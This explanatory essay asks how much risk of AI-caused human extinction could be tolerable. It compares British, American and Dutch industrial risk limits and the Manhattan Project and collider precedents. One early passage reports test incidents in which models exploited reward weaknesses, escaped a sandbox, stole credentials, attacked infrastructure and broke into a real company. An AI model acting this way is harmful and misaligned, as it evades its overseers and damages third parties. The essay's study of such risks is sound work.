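# How much risk of human extinction from AI could be acceptable, and who may decide

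## What residual risk is and why AI raises the question

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen safety measures are in place. Engineers who build chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear reactors expect some residual risk in whatever they build, and regulators limit how much is allowed. In September 2026 several people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) said publicly that the systems their industry is building might kill every human being, and some put the chance at one in ten or more. There is no agreement on how much of this risk, if any, an AI developer may leave in place, or on who would have the authority to decide.

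Suppose, for example, that a fault in a chemical plant pushes the pressure in a vessel above the safe limit once every ten years on average. Engineers fit a relief valve to let gas out before the vessel bursts. Suppose also that such valves stick shut one time in a hundred. The vessel will then burst about once in a thousand years (1/10 × 1/100). A second valve reduces this to once in 100,000 years if the two valves fail independently, but the gain is much smaller if the same corrosion can jam both. No number of valves brings the chance to zero. At some point the owner stops adding them, and the workers and neighbours bear the remaining risk. In Britain, the owner has a duty to make that risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

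Risk in this sense combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, usually by multiplying them. If the vessel bursts once in a thousand years and each burst kills five people, it kills 0.005 people a year on average. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, does the same calculation for extinction. Because more than eight billion people are alive, cutting the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.1% saves more than eight million lives in expectation. But a 0.1% chance of killing everyone and the certain death of eight million people give about the same product, even though only the first could end the species. Much of the philosophical argument about extinction is over whether, and how much, that difference matters.

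AI developers use training methods meant to give a system the aims they want it to have (the field calls this alignment), test the system before release, and monitor it afterwards. But they have no method that would prove a powerful system aligned. They train a very large network on examples and rewards and then observe how it behaves, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. Good behaviour in a test is evidence about the situations in the test, but a system far more capable than its predecessors will meet situations that no one thought to include.

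AI models have also behaved badly in tests. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* describes an experiment with a model trained in an environment where it could exploit weaknesses in its reward system. During cyber evaluations, the model broke out of a simulated sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to finish its task. That experiment took place in a controlled setting, but in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into a real company, Hugging Face, during a test. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the break-in.

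Whoever builds a much more powerful AI system accepts some chance of catastrophic misalignment, in which the system pursues aims its makers did not intend, with disastrous and possibly irreversible results. That chance need not be large. Airliners also carry a risk of crashing that nobody can rule out, but airlines can estimate it from many millions of flights, and after each crash there are people left to correct the design. A failure that kills everyone has no such record from which to estimate the risk, and it would leave nobody to correct the design.

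### Extinction, catastrophe and permanent loss of control

"Doom", the usual word in this debate, covers very different outcomes. Human extinction means that nobody is left. Nate Soares spoke of "the last human drawing the last breath" in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks building superhuman AI would likely cause extinction.

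A catastrophe can be far smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 experts answered three rounds of questions, defines it as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than US$100 billion in losses. A million deaths is about one person in 8,300 worldwide, and a single very bad hurricane can cost US$100 billion. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. They also estimated the risk that would remain after cost-effective countermeasures, which is residual risk in the strict sense. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, all 24 figures fell with these countermeasures, and five stayed above 10%. These figures are alarming, but they are estimates of catastrophe, not extinction.

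Humanity could also survive but permanently lose control of its future to AI systems that it can no longer correct or switch off. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, sees "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He expects that if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, and then "most people could die" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). That would fall short of extinction, which is a large difference for anyone who cares mainly about the survival of the species.

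### Yearly and one-off probabilities

A probability of disaster means little until one knows what period it covers. The owner of the pressure vessel would state it per year, because the vessel runs year after year. Call the chance of disaster in any one year p. The chance of getting through that year is 1 − p. If p stays the same and one year's luck does not affect the next, the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one disaster in that time is

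1 − (1 − p)^n

A 1% chance of extinction each year gives about a 39% chance over 50 years, since 0.99^50 is about 0.605. Adding 1% fifty times gives 50%, which is too high because extinction can happen only once. Over 100 years the chance is 63%, and any fixed yearly chance, however small, approaches certainty over a long enough period. The total levels off below 100% only if the yearly chance falls fast enough. For example, if the risk starts at 1% a year and shrinks by a tenth each year, the total never exceeds about 9.5%.

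A one-off probability applies to a single event. Perhaps the danger lies in the first superintelligence anyone switches on, and a good outcome there would make all later ones safe. Humanity would then run the risk once, and 1% would stay 1%. If each new model instead brings a fresh risk, n is the number of models rather than years, and 200 releases at 0.1% each give a total risk of about 18%. People who quote a number for AI risk often do not say which they mean, so a limit of "1%" could be fairly strict or far too lax.

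### What insiders and surveys estimate

The estimates reached a wide audience in September 2026. In a thread on X on 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Klainerman (2026), who thinks the thread's warning is overblown, reports in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that it had more than 170 million views within days.

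Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, then backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. As Financial Express notes, this was his personal view, not the company's, and he later said that the risk from present models is low, so the number concerns systems that do not exist yet. He added that researchers do not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk is about 1.05% a year, and fifty years at that rate would bring the total to 41%. Hubinger's statement does not imply an even spread, however, and the risk could well be concentrated around a few steps in AI development.

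Other well-known estimates look close to his. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. Axios lists these alongside 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei gave that figure in 2025 as the chance that things go "really, really badly", which covers much more than extinction and specifies no timeframe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe ranging from 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, by Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning.

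Amodei quickly responded by publishing a call to slow the development of the most advanced models, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told his staff that he was open to slowing down. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* also reports that optimists disagreed, pointing out that people had adapted to nuclear power and the Y2K bug, and that even a very strong AI would need humans to build things for it in the physical world. Cynics suspected the big companies of seeking regulation that would keep smaller rivals out.

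Surveys are a better guide to what the field thinks than a few individuals with strong views, some of whom chose their jobs because of those views. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives this wording with the results of the 2023 round. Because the question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, the probability a respondent assigns to extinction alone can be no higher than their answer. AI Impacts published the fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, and Portfolio's Hungarian account of it, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói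 félnek* (2026), gives the risk figures.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts and later scores their accuracy, asked a different question, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. It asked both AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate prediction.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | By when | Estimate | Source |
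|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Kestin and Soares |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| AI experts | Spring 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2030; 2050; 2100 | Medians 0.3%; 2%; 5% | Insider.gr |
| Superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2030; 2050; 2100 | Medians 0.1%; 0.88%; 2.4% | Insider.gr |

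The means in the first two rows are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Across three versions of the question in the latest round, 51% of the researchers gave an answer of at least 10%, and 26% gave one of at least 25%. The 2023 answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). That paper also reports a median answer of 10.0% from 241 AI language models. Such models learn from what people have written, including on this subject, so their answers are hardly an independent opinion.

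The estimates in the last two rows are further from Hubinger's than they look. By the formula above, the experts' medians amount to between 0.06% and 0.09% a year throughout the century, less than a tenth of the yearly rate that his 10% implies. The experts were also asked about a lesser disaster, which has to be at least as likely as extinction. Different expectations about the speed of AI progress may explain part of the gap, since both groups' probabilities roughly doubled when the institute told them to assume rapid progress.

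All these figures are judgements. There is no record of past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a frequency, and whether anyone could measure such a probability is itself a hard problem. The answers also vary with the wording of the question. In the 2023 round, a narrower question about human inability to control advanced AI leading to extinction or disempowerment had a median of 10%, twice that of the general question, although the narrower event cannot be more likely. Persuasion can change the answers too. Kestin and Soares polled 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard at which Soares argued his case, and the median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The audience was self-selected, and of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

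The results also depend on who replies. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the latest round, and about one in ten answered. The survey team thinks it probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less. The answers were more than 18 months old when they appeared, and they predate most of the events that set off the September debate.

Some sceptics reject such estimates altogether. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and that people "need to be able to prove or disprove them". That is a fair objection to treating 10% as a finding, but it is not a reason to use zero, which is also a judgement. The surveys support the more modest claim that a large share of AI researchers, who have no obvious motive to frighten anybody, do not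 consider the chance negligible.

An estimate also does not settle what to do. The researchers who answered in December 2024 split almost evenly over the best pace of development for the next five years, with 34% favouring faster, 29% the present pace and 34% slower. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a different survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Axios observed that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. That is surely right, but people do tolerate some risk from all three.

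The dispute therefore has to be split into three questions. The ethical question is whether anyone may accept a chance of extinction, however small and whatever the benefit. The technical question is how to state a limit and check that an AI system stays within it. The third question is who has the authority to set the limit, since it would apply to everyone alive and anyone who might be born later. A person could think a one-in-a-million chance is worth taking for a cure for cancer, doubt that any test could show the chance to be that small, and still deny that a company in San Francisco may take it on behalf of a farmer in Bihar.

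## How nuclear, aviation and chemical safety rules decide what risk is tolerable

Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and chemicals have had to address the same problem for disasters smaller than human extinction. They decide how much risk an operator may impose on other people, require evidence that the risk is that low, and act under laws passed by a legislature. Their limits use different units. Britain limits the risk to a person per year, American aviation rules limit risk per hour of flight, and NASA limits it per mission.

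### Three bands of risk

The British scheme grew out of a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. The inquiry's leader, Frank Layfield, recommended that the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish guidelines on how much nuclear risk was tolerable, according to the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*. HSE published them in 1988, and its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme to every kind of workplace hazard.

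HSE sorts risks into three bands. It rules out unacceptable risks, whatever their benefits, in all but exceptional cases. Broadly acceptable risks are so small that HSE asks only for ordinary good practice. Tolerable risks fall between the two, and people put up with them for their benefits. The operator has to assess these risks properly, keep them as low as reasonably practicable and review them periodically. HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". Society as a whole may be willing to live with a risk even though some of the people exposed to it object.

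| Boundary | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million a year | 1 in a million a year |

These figures limit individual risk, the chance per year that a given person dies from the hazard. HSE usually calculates it for a hypothetical person, such as a child who never leaves the house nearest to a nuclear site. An employer therefore cannot lower this risk figure by replacing workers every few months to shorten each one's exposure.

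HSE based its boundaries largely on what industry could achieve and what the public already put up with, rather than deducing them from an ethical principle. It chose one in a million because that adds only 0.01% to the risk of death people already face, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. Mains electricity carries about the same one-in-a-million risk, and people accept it. The upper limits came from international agreements and from the industries that are hardest to make safe. HSE admits that these limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, farming, forestry and related work killed about 1 worker in 13,000, the worst rate among the industries HSE lists, but still only a thirteenth of the limit.

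In the top band, HSE applies what it calls an equity-based criterion, which holds that nobody should have to bear more than a certain risk, however much others gain. Below that limit, it mostly weighs costs against benefits. Most later proposals for limits on dangerous technology have to combine these two ideas in some way.

HSE does not apply the numbers mechanically. Firefighters may briefly take a risk above the limit to save a life. Gas in homes killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, which is below the broadly acceptable level, but HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks. Britain has also banned a few substances outright. One is 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that turns to vapour easily, so no control measure seemed reliable.

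In its 1992 nuclear guidance, HSE said that other industries need not have precisely the same limits, because people tolerate some hazards more readily than others. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* nevertheless applies the same three bands to chemical sites where a major accident could happen. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which grew out of a division of HSE, also uses them. Under ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, the chance that a radiation accident kills any one person, on or off the site, should be below 1 in 10,000 a year. A plant that exceeds this may keep running only if nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term and the operator has a clear plan to reduce the risk. Otherwise, ONR considers shutting it down.

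### What "reasonably practicable" means

An operator that stays below the upper limit still has a legal duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. The test for this comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner had died when part of an underground roadway collapsed, and the Court of Appeal considered whether it had been reasonably practicable to make the roadway secure. The test weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". An employer is excused only if it shows that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Parliament used the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" in the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, and regulators treat ALARP as meaning the same thing.

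Ordinary hazards don't require a calculation. A machine with moving parts needs a guard because that is established good practice. In ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, inspectors ask the operator what more it could do and why it should not do it. For a novel installation, ONR says good practice is only a starting point, and the operator has to argue the case in more detail.

A calculation can support the argument. Consider 100 people who work beside a hazard that gives each of them a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year. A new barrier would cut this to 1 in 100,000 for the plant's remaining 30 years. The number of deaths it prevents, on average, is

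100 × 30 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) = 0.27

Comparing this with the cost of the barrier requires the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a society spends, or people are willing to pay, to prevent one expected death. HSE used about £1 million in 2001 prices, a figure it borrowed from road safety. The value is based on what people would pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £10 to cut their own chance of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £1 million to prevent one death on average. At that value, the barrier is worth £270,000.

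The owner must spend more than £270,000 if necessary, because the law allows refusal only when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The law sets no number for this, but John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the Sizewell B inquiry that the factor for workers should be up to three. A factor of three raises the limit here to £810,000. The owner would then have to install a £500,000 barrier, even though it costs nearly twice its calculated value, but could refuse one that costs £2 million. British government departments now value a prevented death at roughly £2 million, which would double both the £270,000 value and the £810,000 limit.

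These amounts are not adjusted for timing, although the owner pays for the barrier at once and the benefit is spread over 30 years. In 2001 HSE discounted future benefits by 6% a year but raised the value of safety by 4% a year as incomes grew, which gives a net discount rate of a little under 2% a year. That lowers the benefit from £270,000 to about £204,000, and the spending limit at a factor of three to about £611,000. The choice of factor affects the limit more than discounting does. Locke suggested a factor of about two for low risks to the public and about ten for higher ones, and a factor of ten would raise the undiscounted limit to £2.7 million.

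ONR does not accept such calculations as an operator's only argument, or as a justification for an intolerable risk. It does not consider whether the operator can afford a safety measure, because a poor company owes its workers the same protection as a rich one. It also leaves out national benefits, such as cutting carbon emissions or maintaining the electricity supply, because it thinks it has no legal authority to weigh them.

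Critics think this system has become far too strict. The UK government's review describes ALARP in the nuclear industry as a ratchet that forces risk ever lower for negligible benefit. It traces one target for radiation outside a nuclear site to a risk of one in a million. If a dose of one sievert raises the chance of a fatal cancer by 5 percentage points, a one in a million chance corresponds to 0.02 millisieverts a year. A transatlantic flight gives a passenger about four times as much, and the average person in Britain receives more than a hundred times as much each year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. Defenders reply that the target is only the point at which inspectors stop asking for further reductions, but according to the review, companies treat it as a requirement.

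Excessive caution can also cause deaths elsewhere. By the review's figures, one reactor at Hinkley Point C could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon a year by displacing gas, and burning gas harms people's health. If extra safety measures delay the reactor for years, the gas burned in the meantime does harm that ONR may not count. Leaving out that harm can distort a decision, whether or not one shares the reviewers' wish to give more weight to cost and timely delivery.

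The gross disproportion test is now in doubt. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, notes that the court in *Quantum v Baker* called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. The government's reviewers propose replacing it with a test of proportionality, in which the scale of the harm, the cost of the measure and whether the measure would stop a desirable activity would all count. Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future* reports that the Prime Minister accepted the review's recommendations in principle. If the change becomes law, the owner of the plant above would probably have to spend less than three times the barrier's calculated worth. British practice therefore offers AI regulators a well-developed method, but the gross disproportion test, its best-known feature, may not remain part of it.

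### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Such a failure must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines as an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less.

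The figure comes from accident records and a rough assumption. Sassofia (2024), a training company, gives the first part of the reasoning from the European version of the rule. Past flights had about one serious accident per million hours from operational causes and faults in the aircraft. About 10% of these accidents were due to failures in the aeroplane's systems, or one per ten million hours. It seemed reasonable that a new design should do no worse. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, a trade magazine article, supplies the last step. A large aircraft might have 100 different failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each may use up only a hundredth of the total:

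1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aeroplane. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours. A failure condition right at the limit would then occur 0.09 times on average, which fits the FAA's description of an extremely improbable failure as one not expected in the life of the whole fleet. A hundred such conditions would cause about nine accidents, and any that the designers had overlooked would add to that number.

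Engineers cannot test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so they estimate how often it will fail catastrophically by combining the failure rates of its parts. Two units that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, provided they fail independently. Because the calculation depends on such assumptions, the FAA generally does not accept it alone as proof that a failure is extremely improbable. The FAA also generally requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, manufacturers may instead follow a disciplined development process meant to catch design errors.

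The FAA also exempts emergency exits and emergency lighting from the numerical rule, because so many factors can lead to an evacuation that no one can calculate its probability. Manufacturers instead have to provide particular design features or show that the equipment is reliable.

### Limits relative to everyday danger, and limits for volunteers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares the risks from a reactor with the risks people nearby already face. Under the safety goals it adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average neighbour's risk of accidental death, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying from cancer among people living nearby. If about 1 in 2,000 Americans die in accidents each year and about 1 in 500 die of cancer, the goals allow an added annual risk of death of about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000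 respectively.

The first goal is about 200 times stricter than the British upper limit for the public, but the two are used differently. A regulator would normally forbid an activity above the British limit, and ALARP then leads operators to reduce risk well below it. The American figures are goals for the regulator's own policy, and a plant does not lose its licence merely because its estimated risk is slightly above them. A relative goal also changes with the background risk, so if road deaths fell by half, the risk allowed to a reactor would fall too, even though the reactor had not changed.

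NASA tolerates far more danger to its astronauts. For the commercial spacecraft that take crews to the International Space Station, it set a limit of 1 in 270 for the chance of losing the crew on a mission of about 210 days. That is almost four times the risk that HSE allows a worker in a year, though lower than the Space Shuttle's actual rate of two crews lost in 135 flights. Astronauts are trained volunteers who know the odds, and each capsule carries only a few of them. Their consent explains much of the gap between this limit and the limits for people who live near a reactor.

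### Accidents that kill many people at once

Individual risk can be the same whether people would die together in one disaster or separately. If a plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of exploding and killing all 1,000 people in a nearby village, each villager's risk is a tenth of the British limit for the public. The risk is the same for 1,000 people in separate homes around the country if each has a faulty boiler with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing them. Both groups would average one death every hundred years, but only the explosion would kill 1,000 people at once. HSE calls the chance of a single event killing many people "societal risk" and sets separate limits for it.

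Regulators show societal risk on an F-N curve, which plots F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N. For example, if a site has a leak that kills five people once in 1,000 years and an explosion that kills 200 once in 100,000 years, F is 0.00101 at N = 5 and 0.00001 at N = 200. Both axes are usually logarithmic, so that small accidents and rare disasters fit on one graph. The site passes if its curve stays below a line that the regulator has drawn.

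Under HSE's single-point criterion, an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE took this limit from the case of Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a large group of industrial installations stood near people's homes. Parliament discussed studies of the danger, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. British regulators have used the number from this political judgement about one place ever since.

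Analysts usually judge accidents of other sizes by extending the point into a line, F = 0.01/N, where F is the frequency and N the number of deaths. On this line, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The Netherlands developed a much steeper guide value for industrial sites, F = 0.001/N² for accidents that kill ten or more. Local authorities could allow a site to exceed it if they gave reasons.

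| Deaths in one accident | British criterion, extended | Dutch guide value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in a billion a year |

The site with the leak and the explosion passes the British test easily. Its explosion is 400 times too frequent for the Dutch one.

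The slopes reflect a disagreement about large disasters. The British line allows accidents that kill 100 to 1,000 people to cause as many expected deaths as accidents that kill 10 to 100, while the Dutch line allows them to cause only a tenth as many. People who favour the steeper Dutch slope say that a large disaster does harm beyond the sum of its deaths, because it can destroy a community, overwhelm hospitals and ruin trust in the authorities. Opponents say that each victim loses the same thing however many others die, so a country that spends extra to prevent deaths in large groups will save fewer people overall. Engineering cannot settle this dispute, which also arises, on a much larger scale, when the group is all of humanity.

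ONR's draft is stricter than the extended British line. For radiation accidents that eventually kill 100 or more people, it treats a risk above 1 in 100,000 a year as unacceptable, and its inspectors would stop pressing for improvements once the risk fell below 1 in 10 million a year. The same thresholds apply whether an accident kills 100 people or 100,000. For very large or sudden releases of radiation, however, ONR also sets a requirement that is about as close as these rules come to demanding zero risk. Operators must show "practical elimination", meaning that the sequence of events is physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely.

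HSE also tolerates less risk when avoiding it is cheap. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's risk of death would be more than 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the usual upper limit for the public. Refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs much less than making an existing plant safer or moving people who already live there. An activity that has not started can therefore face a tighter limit than one that a country already depends on.

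### What these rules take for granted

All these schemes need a record of failures. HSE could compare its limits with death rates in farming and mining, and the aviation figure is based on the accidents of earlier aircraft. A new reactor has no accident record of its own, but engineers know how often its pumps and valves fail. Where such knowledge is missing and the likelihood of an event is highly uncertain, HSE doesn't use a numerical limit. It assumes that the event will happen and considers only the consequences. That procedure would be far stricter than a limit of one in a million if it were applied to a machine that might kill everyone.

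The harm also has to have a rough upper bound. HSE warns that its criterion for 50 deaths may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The value of a statistical life has a similar limitation, because it comes from what people pay to avoid very small risks. Someone who pays £10 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death would not normally accept £1 million to die for certain. The method works for a barrier that protects 100 workers, but becomes doubtful when the loss is too large for any payment to make up for it.

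Industrial regulators also expect people to learn from accidents. Operators of nuclear plants must regularly review their safety cases, the structured arguments that their plants are safe, and take account of incidents elsewhere. Good practice improves as engineers find out what went wrong. If a limit turns out to be too loose, people will die, but regulators can then tighten it. This makes it easier to justify tolerating a risk whose size is somewhat uncertain.

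Tolerating a risk also assumes that we can identify who benefits from it. Workers receive wages, and a power station's neighbours use electricity, though perhaps no more than people a hundred miles away. HSE accepts the higher limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public only where others impose the risk "in the wider interest of society". Risks can also fall on people who do not yet exist, and ONR expects operators to give future generations the same protection as the present one.

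Finally, somebody other than the operator has to check the figures and be able to stop the work. A nuclear operator in Britain needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, and its managers cannot decide for themselves whether they have done enough. But the government's reviewers argue that ministers, rather than regulators, should define what nuclear risk is tolerable, because this is a judgement about what society values. They say regulators had been making that judgement only because the government had failed to.

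## What those rules imply when a failure could kill everyone

People who responded to HSE's consultation on its three bands of risk accepted the framework as "universally applicable". They probably had factories and power stations in mind. For a hazard that could kill all 8.2 billion people alive, the individual risk that HSE calls broadly acceptable is about 820,000 times higher than its limit for accidents that kill many people at once would allow. The Dutch rule for such accidents is about 82 billion times stricter than that limit.

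### From 50 deaths to 8.2 billion

Someone who lives beside a chemical plant may be away when it explodes, or may survive, so their risk of death is lower than the chance of an explosion. In an event that kills everyone, each person's risk of death equals the probability of the event. A 1 in a million chance each year that AI kills everyone therefore gives each person a 1 in a million risk. That looks small for an individual, since constant exposure to a risk of that size shortens an average life by about one day, according to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*. But across the world's population, it means 8,200 deaths a year on average (8.2 billion × 1/1,000,000). HSE's upper limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, would allow 820,000 deaths a year on average and about a 1% chance of extinction per century.

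Individual limits take no account of how many others would die at the same time. The limit lines that regulators draw on F-N curves do, and they have the form

F = C / N^α

where C sets the height of the line and α its slope. The extended British criterion has C = 0.01 and α = 1, and the Dutch guide value has C = 0.001 and α = 2. ONR's single threshold for radiation accidents that kill 100 people or more amounts to a slope of zero.

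| Rule applied to extinction | Highest yearly chance | Average deaths a year at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk, British upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 |
| ONR draft, unacceptable above | 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 |
| Individual risk, broadly acceptable level | 1 in a million | 8,200 |
| British societal criterion, extended | 1.2 in a trillion (1.2 × 10^-12) | 0.01 |
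| Dutch guide value, extended | 1.5 × 10^-23 | About 10^-13 |

An event at the extended British limit would happen about once in 820 billion years, roughly 60 times the age of the universe.

With a slope of 1, an accident that happens as often as the limit allows causes an average of one death per century, whether it kills 50 people or everyone. *Flood risk evaluation*, a course text, calls this slope risk neutral and a slope of 2 risk averse. The British and Dutch results differ almost entirely because of the slope, which contributes a factor of 8.2 billion, while the different values of C contribute only a factor of ten.

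Experience with industrial accidents cannot show which slope is right for extinction. Suppose two regulators start from HSE's limit for 50 deaths, but one uses a slope of 1 and the other a slope of 1.5. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, their limits differ by a factor of about 4.5, and they could use real cases to argue about that difference. For 8.2 billion deaths, which is 164 million times HSE's starting point, their limits differ by a factor of almost 13,000.

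The starting points are also local. HSE took its criterion from Canvey Island, and the Dutch first developed theirs for filling stations that sold liquefied petroleum gas. Both criteria apply to a single site, and it is unclear whether the equivalent for AI is a model, a company or the whole industry. Both also count only deaths, so they give no extra weight to there being no survivors. The results in the table would therefore make poor limits. But they show how much a limit would depend on which industrial rule a regulator chose, which the regulator may not realise.

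### Compton and the burning atmosphere

Scientists have occasionally had to judge a risk of this kind before an experiment. During the Second World War, some physicists building the first atomic bomb feared that its heat might start a chain reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. They could not test this safely, so they relied on calculation.

AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes the novelist Pearl S. Buck's 1959 account of talking to Arthur Compton, who led the bomb project's Metallurgical Laboratory. She wrote that Compton would have stopped if calculations had put the chance of destroying the Earth above about three in a million, but they put it slightly lower.

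Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied in 1976 that there had ever been such a probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he said. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) reports that he contacted Bethe in 2000 and received a similar answer through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". The Los Alamos study supports Bethe. It gave strong physical reasons why the reaction would not spread, though it recommended further work, and Kent found nothing in it that could be used to calculate a probability.

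Bethe was disputing the estimate, however. Compton could have had a limit of three in a million even if the figure he compared with it wasn't based on a real calculation. He lived for three years after Buck's article appeared and, as far as anyone knows, never corrected it. Kent and AI Impacts both infer that he probably did say it.

If so, Compton set a limit on a one-off risk, not a yearly one. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit amounted to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. He had an unusually strong reason to take a risk, because he and his colleagues believed they were competing with Nazi Germany. Yet he told Buck that accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind. That is hard to reconcile with accepting a three-in-a-million chance, unless he regarded such a small chance as practically zero. The public learned of the question only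 many years later.

### Colliders and Kent's limit

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start a collider that would smash gold nuclei together, and press reports raised fears that it might destroy the Earth. Physicists paid most attention to "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of exotic matter. If negatively charged strangelets could exist and the collider made one, the strangelet might absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it consumed the planet.

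Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to believe that this could not happen. They also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Busza and colleagues, whom Brookhaven's director had asked to review the danger, based their argument on the Moon having survived such collisions. Their upper bound on the chance of catastrophe during the collider's ten-year life ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion, depending on their assumptions. Dar and colleagues, writing for CERN, the European physics laboratory planning similar experiments, used the observed rate of exploding stars to get a main bound of 1 in 50 million.

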